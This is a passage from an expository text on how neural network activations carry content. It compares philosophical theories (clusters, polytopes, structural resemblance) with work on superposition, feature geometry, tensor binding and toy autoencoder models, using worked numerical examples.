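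As with Elman's trees, nesting does not work well for attributes that cross, such as number and part of speech. The plural nouns at (1, 4) and the plural verbs at (8, 5) are far apart, and no level of the tree groups them without including the singulars. On Shea's theory, widely separated patterns must belong to different vehicles with different contents. "Plural noun" and "plural verb" are different contents, but nothing in the clusters corresponds to the plurality they share. An analyst could bring the plurals together by projecting every pattern onto the second unit's axis before clustering, but then the direction would be serving as the vehicle of content, a role the theory gives to clusters.

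### Azhar's polytopes

*Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks* (Azhar, 2014) avoids this problem by placing the borders between regions where the network's answer changes. The resulting polytopes are larger than those of Black and colleagues, which have borders where single units switch on or off.

Townsend gives a simple case with two hidden units and one output unit,

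y = tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3),

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activity levels and tanh is a function that squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1. If positive outputs mean one class and negative outputs another, the line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 divides activation space into two polytopes. It makes no difference whether the recorded patterns cluster, or whether there is a gap at the border.

When a network has several output units, each divides the whole hidden space at its own border. For the six words, an output unit for grammatical number could divide the space where the second hidden unit's activity is 3, and one for part of speech could divide it where the first hidden unit's activity is 5. Plural nouns and plural verbs would then lie in the same region for number but in different regions for part of speech. Because every pattern lies in one region for each output unit, the regions can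 carry contents that group the same words in different ways, which a single set of clusters cannot.

To say what a polytope represents, Azhar uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Each pairing of an input class c with a region r contributes

p(c, r) log₂ [p(c, r) / (p(c) p(r))],

where p(c, r) is the probability that an input belongs to class c and its pattern falls in region r. The content of a region is that an input of a certain class is present, namely the class that contributes most.

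Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, five cats and five dogs. One region contains all the cats and one dog, and the other contains the remaining four dogs. In the first region, cats contribute 0.37 bits to the mutual information between region and animal, and dogs contribute −0.16, so the region's content is "cat" and the network misrepresents the dog there as a cat. In the second region, dogs contribute 0.40 bits and cats contribute nothing.

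Azhar also claims to solve the disjunction problem, an old difficulty for theories that base content on correlation. If the stray dog reliably activates the region, the region could mean "cat or that dog", which would make the response correct. Mutual information alone does not exclude this reading, since a class made up of the cats and the stray would contribute 0.44, more than the cats alone. The method gives the intended answer only if the candidates are limited to the classes the network was trained on. This limit plays much the same role as Shea's appeal to natural properties, but it means that a region can only represent one of those classes, whereas Shea's clusters can represent an intermediate property such as being a vowel.

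### Whether networks process regions

Townsend credits Jon Opie with an objection to both theories. Each layer of a network multiplies particular activity levels by particular weights. It does not transform clusters or polytopes, so the pattern of activity causes the output and the region around that pattern seems to do nothing. If contents are supposed to help cause behaviour, regions seem to be the wrong vehicles for them.

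Townsend suggests that Shea and Azhar could reply by treating every pattern in the region as a vehicle with the same content. Shea himself answers that the puzzle arises whenever a system can be described at two levels. For example, a particular voltage drives a computer's circuit, but it is still true and useful to say that the circuit responded to a 1.

The exact voltage in a circuit can be ignored because the circuit responds almost identically to every voltage in the permitted range. The reply therefore needs evidence that differences within a cluster also have little effect on later layers, and cluster analysis does not test this. Shea's thesis proposes a suitable test. The analyst would measure how strongly the next layer responds to small changes at each point of activation space, mark where the response is large, and redraw the clusters to fit. The results would resemble the stable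 regions that Janiak and colleagues later looked for. But Shea would let the analyst adjust the threshold for a large response until it produced a reasonable number of regions, and would prefer divisions that gave simple contents. A good fit between regions and contents would then partly reflect those choices.

The modest version allows a more direct answer to Opie. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of activations, so its input from x + y is its input from x plus its input from y. Each part of the pattern contributes separately, at least until the unit's non-linear function is applied. A direction can therefore have its own effect within a pattern, in a way that a region cannot.

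### Structural resemblance

O'Brien and Opie avoid the objection because their vehicles are individual activation patterns. They hold that content comes from a resemblance between the whole set of patterns and the domain it represents. Townsend explains that this is a second-order resemblance. The relations among the patterns mirror relations among colours, although the patterns for red samples are not themselves red. A weather map works in the same way, since lines that are close together correspond to a steep change in pressure.

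A set of vehicles resembles a set of objects if at least some of the vehicles can be paired one to one with objects, and some of the relations among the vehicles with relations among the objects, so that whenever a relation holds between vehicles, the corresponding relation holds between their objects. O'Brien and Opie admit that this condition is weak. They allow stronger forms in which the pairing covers everything, but do not require a perfect match.

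On the structural resemblance theory, two patterns in the same cluster can have slightly different contents. This fits Townsend's finding that colour networks arrange the members of each category somewhat consistently. Townsend therefore argues that structural resemblance explains the networks more fully than clusters or polytopes do. The networks' category averages also closely matched the Munsell colour system.

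These results show that the resemblance exists, but not that it determines what the patterns represent. Townsend's comparison placed five hues at equal distances around a circle. This arrangement looks the same after any of five rotations, with or without a reflection, so ten pairings of its points with the hues fit equally well, and nine of them mismatch at least some hues. Churchland expected that two solids would usually match in only one way, and the small irregularities of a real network may favour one pairing. But it would be odd if a pattern represented red rather than yellow because of those irregularities. More plausibly, it represents red because red samples cause it, which brings back the causal links in Churchland's 1998 account.

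Townsend's small face networks distinguished the same individuals but arranged them in almost unrelated ways. If arrangement determined content, the networks would represent different things. On Shea's theory, clusters for the same person have the same content wherever they lie. A defender of structural resemblance could say that the small networks represent only who each person is, and not how people resemble one another. That description is sensible, but accepting it means conceding that a pattern can represent a person independently of the arrangement.

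### Prototypes and crowded corners

Churchland's prototypes may also not fit the way real activations are distributed. In his diagrams, each category surrounds its prototype, and patterns further from the prototype represent less typical examples. Laakso and Cottrell pointed out in 2006 that activations in networks trained in the usual way are not arranged like this, and Townsend's plots support them by showing activations crowded into corners and edges. A category's average can fall in an empty part of the space, so the supposed prototype of red may be a pattern that no red sample produces.

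Even when a category occupies a single corner, a pattern's distance from the average does not determine how strongly the next layer responds to it. An output unit for red might have weights of 2 and −1 from two hidden units whose activity stays between 0 and 1. If the average red pattern is (0.8, 0.2), the output unit receives a total of 1.4. The patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally far from that average, so they are equally typical of red by Churchland's measure. But the output unit receives 2 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so the first counts as stronger evidence of red. A weighted sum of activity levels with fixed limits always reaches its highest value at a corner, so the average is rarely the pattern that produces the strongest response.

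This problem affects the radical version of Shea's theory less, because a cluster need not be round or have a special central point. Shea can also explain why networks classify typical examples more accurately without supposing that they store a prototype. A typical new sample is more likely to fall among the patterns that training produced.

Clusters crowded into the corners of activation space are a serious obstacle for the modest version. If each unit's activity cannot exceed 1, no input can produce the sum of cluster centres at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.9), which is (1.7, 1.1). The layer would have to represent the combination by some other pattern, whose content would no longer follow from the contents of the two centres. ReLU units have no upper limit, so their range includes such sums.

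## How sums of features look in activation space

Shea allowed an activation pattern to be the sum of several cluster centres. Tim van Gelder had already gone further in *Distributed Representation*, arguing that carrying several contents at once distinguishes distributed patterns from more familiar kinds of representation. If van Gelder is right, assigning one content to each cluster of points looks like a mistake. Whether it is depends on where sums of features fall in activation space, which geometry can determine exactly for small cases.

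The psychologist Michael Dawson questions whether such sums are special to neural networks. His textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, on LibreTexts, discusses a later paper in which van Gelder defined superposition by shared resources. Two contents are superposed if the same units or weights represent both, and this is a matter of degree. Dawson objects that older, symbolic theories of memory also fit this definition, because they often describe a concept as a set of features, so that "has fur" helps to represent both cats and dogs.

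The objection works against the definition by shared resources, which a system can meet without ever representing cats and dogs together. It is weaker against the thesis, which requires one state to represent several contents over the same units at the same moment. In a list of features, by contrast, "has fur" has its own entry, and deleting that entry removes only that content. Andy Clark made a related reply to another critic in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993). He granted that symbolic systems break concepts into small features but held that superposition is still distinctive. The dispute matters little for reading clusters, because a list of features written as ones and zeros is also a sum and can cluster like any other.

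### Sums of bindings

If an activation were a plain sum of features, a picture of a blue triangle and a red square would give blue + triangle + red + square, the same sum as a picture of a blue square and a red triangle. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain the binding problem, the difficulty of representing which property belongs to which object.

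Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved it by multiplying before adding. To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply every activity level in the filler's pattern by every activity level in the role's pattern. The result is their tensor product, f ⊗ r, which needs one unit for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit. The pattern for a whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

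s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For example, let the colours be fillers, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and let the shapes be roles, with square as (1, 0) and triangle as (0.6, 0.8). A red square with a blue triangle gives (1, 0, 0.6, 0.8), and a blue square with a red triangle gives (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0), so the two scenes now have different patterns.

We can find the colour of the square in the first scene by taking the dot product of the square's pattern with each half of the sum. The results are 1 and 0.6, which means red mixed with 0.6 of blue. Smolensky calls the unwanted blue intrusion, and its size here equals the cosine of the angle between "square" and "triangle". Replacing the square's pattern with (1, −0.75) in the dot products removes the intrusion, because that vector has a dot product of 1 with "square" and 0 with "triangle". Smolensky proves that such a vector exists for every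 role in a structure if the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Role patterns can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many role units as roles. If there are more roles than units, accuracy declines gradually. For random role patterns over N units, Smolensky calculated an average intrusion between two bindings of √(2/(π(N − 1))), or about 0.08 for 100 units. At that rate, the intrusions from about 13 bindings would add up to the size of the correct filler. This estimate is cautious because positive and negative intrusions partly cancel.

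Each binding has its own direction in activation space, so what follows about features applies to bindings too.

Smolensky adopted addition as a design choice, while Klindt and colleagues looked for it in a vision transformer trained to classify images. They took a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and compared the sum of the first two activation patterns with the third. Across ten such examples, the sum resembled the combined picture's pattern significantly more than the two separate patterns resembled each other. Adding the pictures' pixels gave no such advantage. This is good evidence that the combined picture's pattern points in roughly the same direction as the sum. However, the researchers measured similarity by cosine, which ignores length, so an average of the two patterns would have scored exactly as well as their sum.

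### Three colours in two units

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition with coloured light. Two units represent three features, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). These are the three directions 120 degrees apart that served in the first section to explain interference. If each light is either off or fully on, there are eight possible sets:

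| Lights on | Activation pattern | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red and blue | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Green and blue | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
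| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single colours form a triangle and the pairs form the same triangle rotated by 180°, so the six points make a regular hexagon. The points for no light and for all three lights both fall at its centre. With a third unit, each colour could have its own axis, and the eight sets would be the corners of a cube. The hexagon is the projection of that cube along the diagonal from the no-light corner to the all-lights corner, which is why those two points coincide.

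If recorded patterns scatter slightly around these positions, cluster analysis can find six clusters around the edge and one in the middle. Red-and-green forms its own cluster, at a distance of 1 from red, 1 from green and 2 from blue, while the single colours lie 1.73 from one another. An analyst who knows that there are three features might ask k-means for three clusters. If all eight sets are equally frequent, one of the best solutions groups red with red-and-green, green with green-and-blue, and blue with blue-and-red, and adds the central points to any one of these groups. Pairing each colour with its other neighbour fits equally well. None of these groups matches a feature, since blue-and-red contains red but is not in red's group.

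The features are still easy to read. A colour's reading is the dot product of the pattern with that colour's direction. Counting a colour as present when its reading is positive gives the right answer for every set of lights except all three, which is mistaken for no lights.

Clustering misses the features because the groups of patterns that contain them overlap. The sets containing red occupy red's own corner, the two corners beside it and the centre. The sets containing green also occupy one of those corners and the centre. A partition puts every point in exactly one group, so it cannot return both groups. If an analyst knew which patterns contained red, the mean of those patterns minus the mean of the rest would be (1, 0), which is red's direction. Clustering can therefore help to find features if each group consists of patterns that share a feature. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used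 Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) describes a procedure that estimates one feature direction from each cluster, which a further step can refine.

### Two components for three features

PCA does no better, since a layer with two units has at most two principal components. In this example it cannot even settle on those two. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the three directions form a tight frame, which means that they cover the plane evenly. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the directions and I is the identity matrix, then

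w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ = 1.5 I.

When the eight sets are equally frequent, each colour has a variance of ¼ and the colours are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is ¼ × 1.5 I = 0.375 I. The points therefore have a variance of 0.375 in every direction, and any perpendicular pair of directions would serve equally well as principal components. The pair the software returns depends on chance variation in the sample.

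Making one colour stronger breaks the tie. If a red light has the value 3 instead of 1, the first component points along red and accounts for 86 per cent of the variance. The second component contrasts green with blue. Whether or not red is on, it is positive when only green is on, negative when only blue is on, and zero when both are on or both are off. PCA therefore finds the dominant feature but does not isolate either of the other two. More generally, principal components are perpendicular, so they cannot all line up with feature directions that overlap, even when the analyst keeps every component.

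### When clusters appear

If features are either on or off, the difference between two activation patterns is made up of the features that only one of them contains. If feature directions are nearly perpendicular and have length 1, the distance between the patterns is about √m, where m is the number of features in which they differ. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a wide layer, because their typical overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/√D in D dimensions (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026). Engineers use the same relation between distance and number of differences when they represent sets of symbols as sums of vectors. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang studied how many dimensions such vectors need for estimating how many symbols two sets share (*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, 2023).

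Clusters therefore appear when only a few combinations occur and each feature has only a few possible values, as with the coloured lights. They also appear when one feature has a much larger effect than the rest. With red at strength 3, the eight sets split into four with red and four without, separated by a gap of 2. An analyst would find two clear clusters and could correctly label them "red" and "no red", though each would still contain every combination of green and blue.

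In this case, clear clusters come with less accurate readings. When red is 3 and green is 1, the dot product for green is −0.5, so the simple rule misses green. Green can still be recovered, because subtracting red's contribution leaves only green's pattern.

Features that tend to occur together can have the same effect as a single strong feature. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) distinguishes context features, which indicate which cluster an input belongs to, from component features, which combine within a cluster. Suppose every pattern has 20 active features, of which ten form a fixed set that marks the context, such as a language, and ten vary freely. Two patterns from the same context typically differ in about 20 features and lie about 4.5 apart, while patterns from different contexts differ in about 40 and lie about 6.3 apart. The contexts are therefore clearly separated,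 even though hardly any two patterns share all 20 features.

### When clusters blur

The gaps disappear when the lights can vary in brightness. If only one light can be on but its brightness varies evenly from zero to full, the three corners become three spokes that meet at the centre. If two lights can be on, and the three pairs are equally frequent, the points fill the hexagon evenly, so no way of grouping them is more natural than another.

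The points fill the hexagon without forming clusters, but each one still has exactly one description that uses at most two colours. We can recover it exactly by taking the point's dot products with the three colour directions, subtracting the lowest from all three, and multiplying by ⅔. For red at 1 and green at 0.4, the dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the procedure returns the original values of 1, 0.4 and 0.

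The limit of two colours is essential because adding equal amounts of all three never moves the point. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red (red at ⅓) gives the same point as a pale salmon (red at 1, with green and blue both at ⅔).

Clusters can also disappear when there are too many combinations of features. With 1,000 on/off features and exactly 20 active at a time, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible sets, and 20 is the low end of the range of 20 to 120 in the simulations of *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). If all sets are equally likely, a sample of a million patterns will almost certainly contain no repeats, so an analyst can't expect to see one cluster per combination.

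Larger clusters would not form either. About 94 per cent of pairs of patterns would share at most one feature, so nearly all pairs would be between 6.1 and 6.4 apart if the feature directions are close to perpendicular. With almost all points about equally far apart, a dendrogram would show no distinct groups. Any clusters in such a layer must come from unequal feature strengths or from features that occur together more often than by chance.

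### How many features can be active

Features can be read back from a sum only if different combinations give different patterns. If two combinations of at most k features give the same pattern, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. This can't happen if every group of 2k directions is linearly independent, so recovery is then always possible in principle. That independence requires at least 2k units. The coloured lights need fewer because brightness can't be negative, which rules out many of the combinations that would otherwise give the same pattern.

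Being possible in principle does not make recovery practical, and trying every combination would take far too long. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, offers a shortcut. Among all the weighted sums that reproduce the pattern, choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. For suitable directions, and random ones are usually suitable, this finds the true features if the number of units M satisfies

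M > c · K log(N/K),

where N is the number of features, K is the largest number active at once and c is a constant. Klindt and colleagues apply this condition to neural networks. For 1,000 features with 20 active, K log(N/K) is about 78. For a million features with 20 active it is about 216, so a thousandfold increase in features does not even triple the required width. Sparsity matters much more than the total number of features.

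The method also assumes that the analyst already knows the feature directions, and finding them is the hard part for a trained network. The directions must also make different combinations of features distinguishable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates superposition with five features in two units, their directions forming a regular pentagon. With the features numbered in order around it, adding the directions of features 1 and 3 gives a point in the direction of feature 2, at 0.62 of its length. If every feature is either 0 or 1, a decoder that knows this can still tell the cases apart, since all sixteen sets of at most two active features give different points. If values are graded, the point could equally be feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, and choosing the sparsest description would give the wrong answer when features 1 and 3 are active.

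The dot products poorly indicate which features are active here, even with on/off features. When features 1 and 3 are active, the dot product is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive.

Such simple readings matter because they are close to what a single layer can do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated how many on/off features can be active at once if each is read with a dot product, a fixed threshold and a ReLU. One of their examples has 50 directions in 25 units, and the dot product of any two is 1/7 or −1/7. With k features active, interference can raise the reading of an absent feature to as much as k/7 and lower the reading of a present one to as little as 1 − (k − 1)/7. For three active features these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them always works. For four, both limits are 4/7, and the reading fails for some sets of features.

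The method is guaranteed to recover every possible set of three active features, but it can often recover larger sets. In an illustration with the same 50 directions and six active features, it picks out exactly those six. For d units and n features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that arrangements of this kind allow about √d active features if every set has to work, and up to about d/log n if a small chance of failure is acceptable. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) reports a similar difference for sets of symbols. The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of the set's size if every set must decode correctly, but only in proportion to the size if any given set just has to be likely to decode correctly.

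Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to work for all sparse inputs, while compressed sensing needs a width roughly proportional to k. An analyst with a good algorithm might therefore recover features that the network's next layer could not read in one step.

### Composition and superposition

Olah traces these limits to two ways of using the same set of patterns. The examples, from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, represent coloured shapes with units that are either on or off. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code gives each of the sixteen coloured shapes its own unit. The compositional code has one unit for each colour and each shape, eight in all. A dense code numbers the objects and writes the number in binary over just four units. Olah calls this maximal superposition, and points out that it treats whole objects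 as the features, as the local code does, rather than colours and shapes.

Counting patterns shows why Olah regards composition and superposition as being in competition. Four on/off units have sixteen patterns. If features can combine freely, n features need 2ⁿ patterns, so the units can represent only four features. If exactly one feature is present at a time, they can represent sixteen. Sparse features fall in between. Five features, of which at most two are active, have 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 possible sets, so by counting alone four units are just enough. When some combinations are rare, the network can use the patterns they would have needed to represent something else.

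For graded units, the number of distinguishable patterns depends on how finely the rest of the network can distinguish activity levels. By Shi and colleagues' formula, two units with a range from −1 to 1 and a resolution of 0.1 have at most 21 × 21 = 441 such patterns. This number does not measure how easy the features are to read. Olah notes that a linear probe, a single weighted sum trained to detect one property, cannot read most colours and shapes from the dense code.

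This distinction helps explain the conflict with clusters. If only one coloured light could ever be on, the patterns would form three clusters, each standing for one feature, even though the three features share two dimensions. Finding the clusters would then be the same as finding the features, and describing each pattern with a single entry, as k-means does, would do no harm.

The compositional code with eight units, on the other hand, has no superposition in the narrow sense, since every colour and every shape has its own axis. Yet it gives sixteen clusters, none of which represents red alone. Clusters fail to match features because features combine, whether or not there are more features than dimensions. With superposition, overlapping directions can also bring unrelated combinations close together or even onto the same point, as with no lights and all three lights.

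### What a cluster label leaves out

A layer's activations can therefore form seven clusters and also represent three features in two dimensions. The feature directions, together with how often each combination of features occurs, determine where the clusters lie. But we cannot infer from the label "cluster 5" that the pattern consists of red and green, or from a list of seven labels that there are three features.

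The positions of the cluster centres contain more information than the labels. Moving from no light to green is the same step as moving from red to red-and-green, so these four centres form a parallelogram. In a local code with one unit each for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, all four patterns are instead 1.41 apart. With separate units for colours and shapes, patterns that share a property are 1.41 apart and patterns that share none are 2 apart. This difference is useful because, as Olah points out, a linear probe could detect "red" in the local code even though it is hard to say that the code has a feature for red. In the six-word example, the steps from singular to plural were similar for nouns and verbs, so that layer's activations nearly formed a parallelogram.

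Rescaling a unit can change the clusters, as it did in the six-point example, but it does not change which features are active. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that the overlaps between feature directions depend on how an analyst measures distance. If the second unit's activity is tripled, the coloured lights form three rows. One contains green and red-and-green, another blue and red-and-blue, and everything else lies between them. K-means with three groups would now return these rows, which show whether green or blue is on without the other. Every pattern is still the sum of the same colours, provided the feature directions are stretched in the same way.

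For the coloured lights, an analyst who learned the three directions could add the active features to each cluster's label, except at the centre. This doesn't work when one cluster contains many combinations of features. In the example with contexts, a cluster identifies the ten features that mark the language. If the other ten come from a pool of 960, there are about 1.7 × 10²³ ways to choose them, and the analyst can determine which ones are active only from the individual activation pattern.

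## Toy networks whose features are known

The directions for the coloured lights were an illustration, and a trained network might arrange its features differently. To find out, researchers build toy networks and generate the inputs from features they have chosen, so they can compare the clusters in the hidden activations with those features. Elman wrote the grammar for his networks, but he had to infer from plots which grammatical distinctions the hidden layer represented. In the simplest toy tasks, the network has to reproduce the value of every feature at its output, so the error for each feature shows how well the hidden layer preserves it.

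### Holding several words at once

Suppose four words have the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The first two patterns add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two, so a network that holds two words by adding their patterns cannot distinguish these pairs. Psychologists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe, after a 1986 argument by Christoph von der Malsburg.

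In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once over the same units. The network developed hidden units that each responded to one letter or one word, and developed more of them when it had to hold more words. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes one of the network's 200 hidden units, which responded selectively to "cot".

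In their 2015 follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues examined when such units appear. Each word consisted of an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, with ten options for each position, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each of these 30 letters, and 200 hidden units. It had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. One network learned a vocabulary of 30 words and another learned 300. For comparison, two more networks learned the same vocabularies one word at a time.

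The researchers then presented all 1,000 words one at a time and gave each hidden unit a selectivity score for each letter. The score is the unit's lowest activity across words that contain the letter minus its highest activity across words that don't. A unit that is fully on for every word with a "k" and off for every other word scores 1.

| Training | Performance on new words | Units scoring at least 0.5 |
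|---|---|---|
| 30 words, one at a time | 81 per cent correct | 0 |
| 300 words, one at a time | 100 per cent correct | 0 |
| Lists from 30 words | Almost complete failure | 0 |
| Lists from 300 words | Nearly as good as on familiar words | 14 |

Bowers and colleagues explain the difference between the two list networks by the number of words that could have produced a given blend. With 30 words, few familiar combinations fit, so the network can output the most likely one, but this bias toward familiar words makes it fail on new ones. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fit, and separate letter units avoid the ambiguity. Making the task harder did not have the same effect on its own. When the researchers cut the hidden layer to ten units and trained the network on single words, learning took ten million trials, but no unit reached 0.5.

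Removing a single selective unit almost never caused errors on words without its letter, and caused errors on about a quarter of the words with it, on average. Two units responded selectively to "i". Removing the one that scored 0.42 caused errors on every word with an "i", but removing the one that scored 0.99 had no effect. The network also still worked without its only selective unit for "x", so it must have represented that letter in some other way as well. A unit's nearly perfect selectivity for a letter is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on that unit.

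A code with a low score is not necessarily ambiguous either. The score detects a feature direction only if it runs along one unit's axis. In the earlier example of the red square, neither unit is selective, yet both features can be read exactly. The networks without selective units might also have had feature directions that spanned several units. A network with one unit per letter still uses superposed coding when it holds several words, though without interference.

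Selective units can have causes other than a memory for several items. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, found no selective units in networks that learned to link random patterns one at a time, under 36 combinations of settings. But they found some in a network that learned to link several photographs of each person to the same output.

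### Packing sparse features into few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave their networks too few hidden units for the features and let training decide what to do. Each input x lists the values of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden units and then tries to restore it:

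h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

summed over inputs and features, where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

Without the ReLU, such a network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. When the features were always active, a network with five features and two hidden units represented two of them in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three, as it would without the ReLU. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

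A smaller case shows why sparsity has this effect. Suppose two equally important features share one hidden unit, and each is active with probability p. The network could use the unit for one feature and always output the other's average value. The expected error is then the variance of the missing feature, p/3 − p²/4. Or it could give the features weights of 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact unless both features are active. When both are active, the weaker feature is read as zero and the stronger one is too low by the weaker one's value, so the expected error overall is p²/3.

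Sharing a dimension is therefore better whenever p is below 4/7. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, dropping one gives a loss of 0.016, while sharing gives a loss of 0.0008. This reduction depends on the ReLU. According to Shi and colleagues, every linear readout of two features stored in one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse they are.

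The same calculation explains why the features form opposed pairs. When only one feature is active, its partner's reading is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it causes no error. A negative bias can remove small positive interference, which would otherwise cause errors, but it also slightly weakens real signals.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the features split into small groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as

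Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1. In an opposed pair, the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has a share of ½. The shares in the trained networks gathered around a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
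|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes are polytopes with a feature direction at each corner. They are unrelated to the polytopes of Black or Azhar, which are regions of activation space. Each group of features occupies a subspace perpendicular to those of the other groups, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly an artifact of their toy model, in which all features were independent and alike.

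"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested features that tend to occur together. When there was enough room, the network gave such features perpendicular directions, since they would otherwise interfere often. With less room, it put their directions side by side. With even less, it merged two correlated features a and b into their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

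In a network with two sets of ten correlated features and only ten hidden units, features in the same set had nearly perpendicular directions, while the directions that overlapped belonged to features in different sets. If real networks do this, PCA could be reasonable for analyzing inputs from a single context, even in a layer with far more features than dimensions.

### Why one network separates what the other packs together

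The memory networks avoided superposition by keeping letters apart, while the autoencoders used it. Much of this difference comes from how often features are active together. The memory network has to return all 27 letters in a list of nine words. At 95 per cent sparsity, a given pair of features in the autoencoder is active together on only one input in 400. When its features were always active, the autoencoder also gave each feature it kept a separate dimension.

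The size of the hidden layer also matters. The memory network had 200 hidden units for 30 letters, enough to give each letter a separate direction. But it also had to store the order of the words, and 30 letters in nine positions make 270 combinations, more than the number of units. It may well have represented these combinations with overlapping directions, but the researchers recorded its units with only one word at a time, so their recordings could not have shown this.

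Whether features line up with single units is a separate question, and the answer depends on the architecture. The autoencoder's output depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same when all the feature directions are rotated together. Rotating them to line up with the units' axes therefore would not reduce the error. A researcher who looked only for selective units would probably find few in the autoencoder, even if every feature had its own dimension. The memory network applies a sigmoid to each hidden unit separately, so its output can depend on how the features line up with the units' axes. In some networks, units may also respond to several features by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes how a unit that happens to correlate with both dogs and aeroplanes at the start of training can end up representing both, even though a low error does not require it.

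The memory network trained on lists from only 30 words is the closest parallel to the autoencoder. Its blended codes relied on most letter combinations never occurring, just as an opposed pair of features relies on the two rarely being active together. Both networks save space by using codes that fail on combinations that were rare in training.

### Interference that helps

In most of the autoencoder experiments the features were independent, but in real text they are correlated. For example, a paragraph that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such correlations using data whose features are still known, a method they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words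 such as prepositions. For each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of the words occur in it. They then trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million of these lists.

The network's reading of word i has three parts inside the ReLU:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal from the word itself, the sum is interference from the other words in the text, and the last term is the bias. Interference is noise for the ReLU and the bias to remove if words occur independently, but it can carry useful evidence if they are correlated.

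Suppose two words always occur together, and the network represents both in the same direction along a single dimension, with a weight of 1/√2 each. When they occur, each word's reading gets ½ from the word itself and ½ from interference by the other, for the correct total of 1. If one word ever occurs alone, both readings are ½, so the two words cannot be distinguished.

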